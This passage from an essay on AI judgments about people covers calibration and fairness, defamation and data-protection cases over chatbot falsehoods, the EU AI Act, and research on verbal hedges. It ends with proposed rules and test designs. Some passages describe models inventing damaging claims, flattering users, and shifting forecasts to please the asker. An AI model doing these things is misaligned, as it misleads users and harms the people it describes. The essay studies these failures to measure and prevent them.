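The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Of the late-born boys forecast at 80%, 16 of 20 get a place, and so do 16 of the 80 forecast at 20%. Yet the coach overlooks half of the late-born boys who succeed, compared with a fifth of the early-born ones.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why this is unavoidable. If $b$ is a group's base rate, $v$ is the share of recommended people who succeed and $m$ is the share of successes that the judge misses, then the share of failures whom the judge wrongly recommends is

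$$f = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m)$$

For the early-born boys, this gives $1 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$. If two groups have different base rates $b$ and the same $v$, they can't also have the same $m$ and the same $f$, unless the judge makes no false recommendations or finds no successes.

To overlook only a fifth of the successful late-born boys as well, the coach would have to recommend about 48 more late-born boys from the 20% group. He would then be right about 80% of the early-born boys he recommends and 38% of the late-born ones, and he would recommend 62% of the late-born boys who fail.

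Stating probabilities and leaving out the recommendation doesn't solve this either, because a similar limit applies to the scores themselves. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a calibrated score can have the same average for the people who succeed in each group, and the same average for those who fail, only if the groups succeed at equal rates or the forecasts are perfect. In the example, the early-born boys who go on to succeed had an average forecast of 68%, and the late-born ones had 50%.

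Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that error rates can differ between groups without being unfair. He imagines people who each carry a coin marked with its bias and are sorted at random into two rooms. A forecaster who predicts each flip using only the marked bias treats everyone alike, but her error rates will differ between the rooms if one happens to contain more lopsided coins. Calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria for fairness that the example doesn't rule out.

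For an AI system that reports probabilities, this is a good argument for calibration. If the system raised its forecasts for late-born boys to even out the errors, a coach would need to know a boy's birthday to interpret a forecast of 50%. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a system that gave every late-born boy the average of 32% would also be calibrated.

Calibration also doesn't make the outcome fair. The late-born boys have a lower base rate partly because clubs prefer boys who mature early, and a model that accurately predicts this preference helps a club continue it. A boy who gets less coaching as a result may then confirm the forecast, as with draft picks and playing time. A club that wants good adult players would do better to have the model predict a different outcome than to adjust its probabilities.

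The law sometimes forbids using an accurate statistic. Women live longer than men on average, so European insurers used to charge the two sexes different premiums. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this.

### Fact, opinion and defamation

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. The speaker must communicate the statement to someone other than its subject, so a chatbot that tells a novelist in private that she has no talent hasn't defamed her. One listener is enough to meet this requirement, as when a chatbot tells a café owner that her partner is a thief.

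Courts distinguish statements of fact, which can be false, from opinions. In the leading American case, a newspaper columnist implied that a high-school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that opinions have no blanket protection. Saying "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that would show it, and a court can test whether those facts are true.

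| Statement | How an American court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "She took €400 from the till in May." | Fact |
| "I think she's a thief." | Implies facts, so much the same |
| "She shouted at staff on ten days, so I think she's a bad manager." | Opinion on stated facts, usually safe if the ten days are true |
| "He won't turn professional." | Forecast, usually opinion |

English law has a similar defence of honest opinion, which requires the statement to indicate its basis. The defence fails if the defendant didn't hold the opinion. It isn't clear how a court would apply that to a company whose chatbot produced the words.

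The best-known American decision about a chatbot is *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, reasoning that the journalist couldn't reasonably have taken the claim as fact, because he had seen warnings about errors and soon found it was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if a reader had believed such a claim and acted on it.

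The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements about him from its AI tools. Google lost its attempt to end the case early in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but there is no finding yet on whether it is liable. American public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This test is awkward to apply to a statement that no employee wrote or read. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the unusual theory in Starbuck's case that a chatbot's output can help prove its maker's malice. The café owner's partner is a private person and would usually need to prove only negligence.

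German courts have been less forgiving. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about a campaign group's funding. Another German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

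All these cases concern invented facts. None of them tested a chatbot's judgment of someone's character from facts that a user supplied.

### Accuracy under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. The campaign group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the GDPR. The first, in 2024, was that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. The second, in 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, and included his real home town and the correct number of children. Neither complaint appears to have produced a final ruling.

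Judgments count as personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are information about the candidate. A candidate can't use the right of correction to improve a bad mark, but the comments would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts. By analogy, an applicant might be able to have a model's assessment corrected if it relied on another person's résumé, but would find it much harder to challenge a harsh reading of her own.

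The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score that a bank relies on heavily. The agency, SCHUFA in Germany, had argued that it only calculated probabilities and that banks made the decisions. The court's reasoning may also apply to a company that sells employers a percentage score for each applicant.

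### What the EU AI Act forbids and regulates

Two bans in the EU's AI Act have restricted judgments of character since February 2025. The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time based on their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics. It applies when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who rejects tenants because an AI system rated them unreliable from years of social media posts would risk breaking this ban.

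The Act also bans systems that rely solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. A system may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban narrowly for private companies, so it probably wouldn't stop a shop from screening applicants for honesty.

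The shop would instead come under the rules for hiring. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or decide on promotion or dismissal. A club that used one to decide which young players to offer contracts would probably be recruiting in this sense. Providers must state how accurate their systems are and design them so that people can oversee them, and employers must tell candidates that they are using one. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no calibration standard. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until December 2027.

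The makers of general chatbots don't sell them as hiring tools, but under the Act, a business that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the duties of a provider. An employer who pastes 200 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best ten may not realise this.

### Does it help to add "probably"?

A hedge like "probably" gives a speaker less protection against a defamation claim than people expect. American courts look at what a statement implies, and "she's probably stealing" still implies that the speaker has evidence of theft. English courts distinguish between alleging that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect her, and that there are merely grounds to investigate. Adding "probably" may reduce an allegation of guilt to one of suspicion, which leaves the defendant less to prove, but he would still have to show that there were real grounds for suspecting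 her.

Data protection authorities see some value in hedges. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has advised organisations to label AI predictions about people as statistically informed guesses, so that nobody mistakes them for facts. But a task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that general warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes are useful but don't satisfy the accuracy principle on their own. A hedge doesn't affect whether one of the AI Act's bans applies, because the bans cover predictions as well as statements of fact.

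Whether "probably" makes a judgment morally acceptable depends on the theory. An evidentialist doesn't object to the word if the probability is above a half. On the middle position, "probably" weakens an assertion and so lowers the standard for making it, but a listener may leave the word out when she repeats the verdict to the staff. Moss would still object if the speaker had only group statistics and ignored the chance that the person is an exception.

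Saying "probably" is also a claim about how likely something is. In the café example, the illustrative figures put the chance that the partner had narcissistic personality disorder at 17% after a complaint like the owner's, so "she's probably a narcissist" would be false. "She might be" would be true, but it would be true of almost anyone, and an owner who hears it will reasonably assume that the chatbot mentioned it because of something her partner did.

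## What rules should a model follow, and how could they be tested?

A café owner who reads that her partner is "probably" honest has to decide what probability the word means, and people interpret such words very differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them.

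Official definitions of "likely" also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. An accusation of theft can have severe consequences, so readers may take "she may be stealing" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended.

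Readers understand a probability word better when a numerical range appears right beside it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) had 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and give the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant. Their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less.

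Putting the number before the word also helps. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study in which people who read "unlikely", alone or before a number, tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. People who read "20% chance (unlikely)" gave answers spread fairly evenly around the right one.

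### Do models choose the right words?

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for. The models' numbers were close to people's, though usually a little higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, so a model would do better to avoid the word.

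Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, conclude that models' expressions of uncertainty differ substantially from people's. Both findings can be true because Duan and colleagues looked at when models hedge, and a model can interpret "likely" as people do but still attach it to the wrong answers. They used people's average interpretations of 115 phrases to check whether a model's more doubtful answers were more often wrong. Usually they were, but on one set of school maths problems, GPT-4o's more doubtful answers were more often right.

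In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models a set of probabilities and asked for a phrase to match, so the models did not have to estimate the probabilities themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing how likely an event was, but only 0.37 for describing how firm the estimate was (0.57 on another measure). Every model defaulted to phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever numbers it was given. A coach therefore learns more from being told that a judgment is "based on one season's statistics" than from a model's description of its own certainty.

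A phrase like "probably" can also indicate different levels of confidence on different subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how consistently 13 models stood by claims they had marked with each phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's consistency when using a phrase on one set of questions differed by 0.11 from its consistency on similar questions and by 0.26 on different ones. Someone who has learned how much confidence GPT-5's "probably" indicates on trivia can't assume that it indicates the same amount in judgments about people.

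Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model should hedge each claim according to how uncertain the model is about it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train for this by fine-tuning a model on answers with suitable hedges. That would improve answers to factual questions, but in a forecast about a boy's career the hedge has to reflect the boy's chances, which can be uncertain even when the model gives the same answer every time.

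### What readers take away

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans how likely answers from older models were to be right. Readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only about 59–60% of the time. Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot mistakes.

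When the wording was "I am not sure" for answers with low internal confidence and "I am sure" for those with high internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more often.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging on a different task, in which 210 people judged whether a model had placed puzzle pieces correctly. The model was right only 36% of the time on puzzles of this kind.

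| What people saw | Average rating of correctness, out of 100 | How much higher they rated right moves than wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| More detailed messages | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged messages | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| The model's own hedges | 61.5 | 8.8 |

Hedged messages helped people about as much as seeing the puzzle board did (26.6). The model's own hedges helped much less, although only 42 people saw them. Even with good hedges, people judged the model too favorably.

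### Nine proposed rules

Developers already ask for calibration in general in their published norms, but nobody seems to have tested a set of rules for judgments about people, so the rules below are proposals.

1. Name the outcome and the date. Unlike "he'll make it", "he'll sign a professional contract before he turns 21" can be scored, and it makes clear that the forecast is partly about clubs' decisions.

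2. Start from the base rate for a named group. Simply quoting the average success rate would have beaten GPT-4.1's forecasts for the chemistry students. If nobody knows the rate, a rough range is better than nothing, provided the model calls it rough.

3. State what the judgment rests on, such as one chapter or one side of a quarrel. A reader who sees only a verdict can't tell whether extra material has made the model surer without making it more accurate, as happened to Oskamp's judges.

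4. Let the known validity limit how far the evidence moves the forecast. Even in a structured interview, with a validity of about 0.42, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average has only an 82% chance of being an above-average worker. Where nobody has measured how well models judge something, the validity of comparable human judgments is a sensible upper limit.

5. Rank coarsely where fine ranking has failed. NFL teams can distinguish first-round players from seventh-round ones, but barely one linebacker from the next. "Clearly ahead", "about level" and "clearly behind" are usually as many grades as the evidence supports.

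6. Report conduct before inferring a trait. Single acts predict other single acts poorly, and a user can check a report of what someone did.

7. Apply the same standard to praise and blame. If one story can't show that a writer lacks talent, it can't show that she has it.

8. Say what would change the verdict. One well-chosen question can be worth more than a mass of records, as in the Dutch birth forecasts, and a user can often supply the missing fact in a sentence.

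9. Don't hedge what is well supported. A hedge on every sentence gives the reader no way to tell the solid claims from the guesses.

Rule 4 limits how far a model can move from the base rate, so the model can still make confident forecasts. For example, it can be 99% sure that an average under-12 player won't turn professional.

A long reply that followed all nine rules would risk making people too confident in it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raise people's confidence even when the extra length doesn't make the answers more accurate. A reply to a quick question usually needs only the outcome, the number and the evidence behind it.

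### A young athlete

Suppose the coach's midfielder plays for an academy where 20 of the last 200 players his age signed a professional contract before they turned 21. His passing figures are better than about five in six of theirs. The coach asks whether he'll turn professional.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | He has the vision and composure of a top midfielder. If he keeps working hard, he'll make it. |
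| Evasive | Every player develops differently, and nobody can predict the future. With the right support, anything can happen. |
| Calibrated | About a 15% chance (unlikely) that he signs a professional contract before he turns 21. One in ten of your recent players did, and his passing is better than most of theirs. That's one season of statistics, and they don't show how he plays off the ball. If he's already training with the first team, his chances are a good deal better. |

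The 15% comes from the formulas for a player one standard deviation above average and a validity of 0.3. With a validity of 0.2 or 0.4, the result would be 13% or 17%, so it doesn't depend much on the exact validity.

The overconfident answer describes his composure with no basis in the statistics. It also allows any failure to be blamed on him not working hard enough. The evasive answer contains nothing false, but it would apply equally well to all 200 players.

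If the boy's true chance is 15%, a coach who takes "he'll make it" as a certainty can expect a Brier score of 0.85, and one who takes "anything can happen" as 50% can expect 0.25. A calibrated answer of 15% gives 0.1275, barely better than the 0.1300 from quoting the academy's base rate. Nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing how often such boys succeed, and a page of passing data can be expected to add little more.

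### A user's short story

A user pastes in a story about two sisters and asks whether it's good and whether she has talent. She plans to send it to a magazine that accepts one story in a hundred.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | This is a stunning piece by a born writer. Any magazine would be lucky to have it. |
| Evasive | Writing is subjective, and different readers will respond to different things. What matters most is that you enjoy it. |
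| Calibrated | The argument in the kitchen is the best scene. Neither sister admits what she wants, and it's still obvious. The first two pages explain what that scene already shows, so cut them. The magazine takes about 1% of what it receives, and I'd put this at roughly 2%. One story can't show how talented you are. Send me a few more, including one you don't like, and I can say more about what you do well. |

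The calibrated answer says plainly that the opening pages repeat the scene, because the user can reread them and check. It is much more cautious about whether the magazine will accept the story. Even if the story is better than five in six of those the editors receive, at a validity of 0.3 its chance of acceptance rises only from 1% to 1.7%.

She may have picked her best story, and asking for one she doesn't like reduces that problem. Telling her "You don't have what it takes" would be as overconfident as the praise, even though a harsh verdict can sound more honest.

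### A manager described as dishonest

An employee writes that his manager told a client a report was finished while the employee was still writing it. He says the manager also blamed head office for refusing pay rises, but a colleague has heard that nobody asked for them. He wants to know whether his manager is a liar and whether to believe a promise of promotion.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | Your manager is a habitual liar who is manipulating you. You can't trust anything he says. |
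| Evasive | There are two sides to every story. It might help to have an open conversation about how you're feeling. |
| Calibrated | If you were still writing the report, what he told the client was false. The pay rises are less clear, because your colleague heard about them from someone else. Two incidents, told by one person, don't show that he lies in general. They are a good reason not to rely on a spoken promise, so ask him to put the promotion and its date in writing. If head office confirms that nobody asked for the pay rises, I'd be more worried. |

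The evasive answer is unfair to the employee because it treats his account of a false statement to a client as a matter of feelings, and so avoids the one thing he probably knows first-hand. The overconfident answer generalizes from two incidents to the manager's character, and then to everything the manager will ever say.

The calibrated answer includes no percentage because no one has measured how often managers break promises or how well this kind of evidence predicts it. A figure such as 70% would look more precise than it is. The employee doesn't need a figure, because asking for the promise in writing has little downside even if the manager is honest.

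### Are hedged verdicts useless?

An estimate of 15% can still help the coach choose a player. If two other boys are at 8% and 5%, he knows which one to choose. He also knows not to promise that boy's parents a career, which he wouldn't have learned from "he'll make it".

If a model avoided hedging by answering only when it was sure, it would withhold a lot of good information. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a model got 25% of its answers wrong and could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as many current methods can. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

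People also seem to tolerate uncertainty better than the objection assumes. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people who received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mind advisers who gave probabilities or ranges. They did dislike it when a confident adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In all but one of Gaertig and Simmons's later experiments (2023), a confidence interval made people at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own.

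Those people weren't asking about their own talent, though. Someone who wants to hear that her novel is brilliant may well prefer the flattering answer, so developers shouldn't rely on users' ratings when they test these rules.

A model can also give firm advice based on an uncertain forecast. If a novelist has a 4% chance of making a living from her books, a model can tell her flatly not to quit her job yet.

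### A test for judgments about people

To test whether a model follows the rules, an examiner needs past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a football association supplies its files on 2,000 players as they were at age 17, and a record of who had signed a contract by 21. The examiner removes names and other identifying details, much as VCBench did for company founders, and asks the model about each player in ordinary language. Graders then sort the claims in its answers into forecasts, comparisons and trait claims, and draw a separate calibration curve for each type.

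A single calibration curve could hide serious overconfidence. Suppose a model makes 300 comparisons and 100 forecasts, all at 80% confidence, and gets 270 of the comparisons right but only 50 of the forecasts. It is right on 320 of the 400 claims, or exactly 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is overconfident in its forecasts.

Each curve needs many cases. If a model correctly gives each of 100 boys a 15% chance of a contract, luck alone could easily produce anywhere from 8 to 22 contracts. The examiner should also compare the model's Brier score with the score for quoting the base rate every time. When the model compares two players, the examiner should show it each pair in both orders and report results separately for large and small gaps between players.

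The next test uses paired prompts, which change only who is asking and, unlike a narrator-swap test, leave the evidence unchanged. The examiner might present the same boy's statistics as coming from his father, from his coach and from a scout at a rival club. If the model tells the father 30% and the scout 15%, it is adjusting its forecast to please someone. Asking the same question several times shows how much the answers vary by chance.

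Finally, the examiner gives the model's answers to readers and asks them how likely each boy is to sign a contract. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts. By this standard, a model that writes "15%" after three paragraphs of praise fails if readers put the chance at 40%. The examiner could also show some readers the answer without the number, to measure how much confidence the tone conveys by itself. Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, towards this goal, and its calibration also improved on biographies, which it hadn't trained on.

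### Remembered outcomes

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore its memory of how an old case ended doesn't work, because models can't reliably date what they know.

Even a partial memory can inflate a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that memory pulls an honest forecast some fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome. The Brier penalty then falls to

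$$(1-w)^2 \times \text{the honest penalty}$$

Suppose a boy signed a contract, and a model with no memory of the outcome would have given him a 10% chance, for a penalty of 0.81. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.20. The gain is largest for surprising outcomes that the press covered heavily, so Tom Brady, picked 199th in the NFL draft, would be a bad test case.

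Examiners often compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can't separate memory from skill. Four of the five leading models they tested did significantly better on older questions, even though every outcome came after the models' cutoffs. This is because models know more about the world close to the cutoff. A better check is to look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the outcomes.

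Anonymising the files helps, but it can also remove useful evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that models were worse at predicting companies' credit downgrades when names and numbers were removed from the texts, and that memory didn't explain the difference. An examiner could keep some of that evidence by replacing an academy's name with its level.

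Hindsight can also affect which cases get into the test, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes for forecasting questions written from later news reports. The association should therefore supply files on every player registered in a given year, including those who gave up football at 18. Unpublished files on obscure players are the safest old cases, but sealed forecasts about current players are safer still. Some of these forecasts, such as who will play most next season, can be checked after a year.

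### Outcomes that depend on opportunity

A model that has learned which boys clubs favour will predict contracts well even if it judges ability poorly. The examiner can also score a second outcome, such as performance per match among players with similar playing time, and check whether the model still has an advantage. This only partly solves the problem, because coaches also decide who gets playing time.

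A cleaner test would choose people by lot. If a club has two places left and six boys it rates about equally, it could draw names, so the model's forecasts couldn't influence who got the chance. Employers could do the same with several candidates near the cutoff. In either case, nobody who makes decisions about these people should see the forecasts until the results are in.

### Character claims with no outcome

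For trait claims, the nearest thing to an outcome is the average opinion of many people who know the person. If a model is 70% confident that each of 200 people is more honest than most, the examiner can check whether acquaintances place about 140 of them in the upper half. Based on the earlier figures, this would take about 40 acquaintances per person. It would still measure reputation rather than the trait itself, so someone who hides her thefts well would count as honest.

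It's easier to test whether a model's claims respond properly to evidence. An examiner could describe one lie by a manager, then add either nineteen other lies he told in different situations or nineteen retellings of the same lie. The model should become much more willing to call him dishonest after the new lies, but hardly more willing after the retellings. Given only the single lie, it should report what he did without judging whether he is dishonest in general.

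Instead of making a claim about a person's traits, a model can sometimes forecast what the person will do. For example, it can forecast whether a manager will put a promotion in writing by Friday, and the employee will know by the weekend whether the forecast was right.
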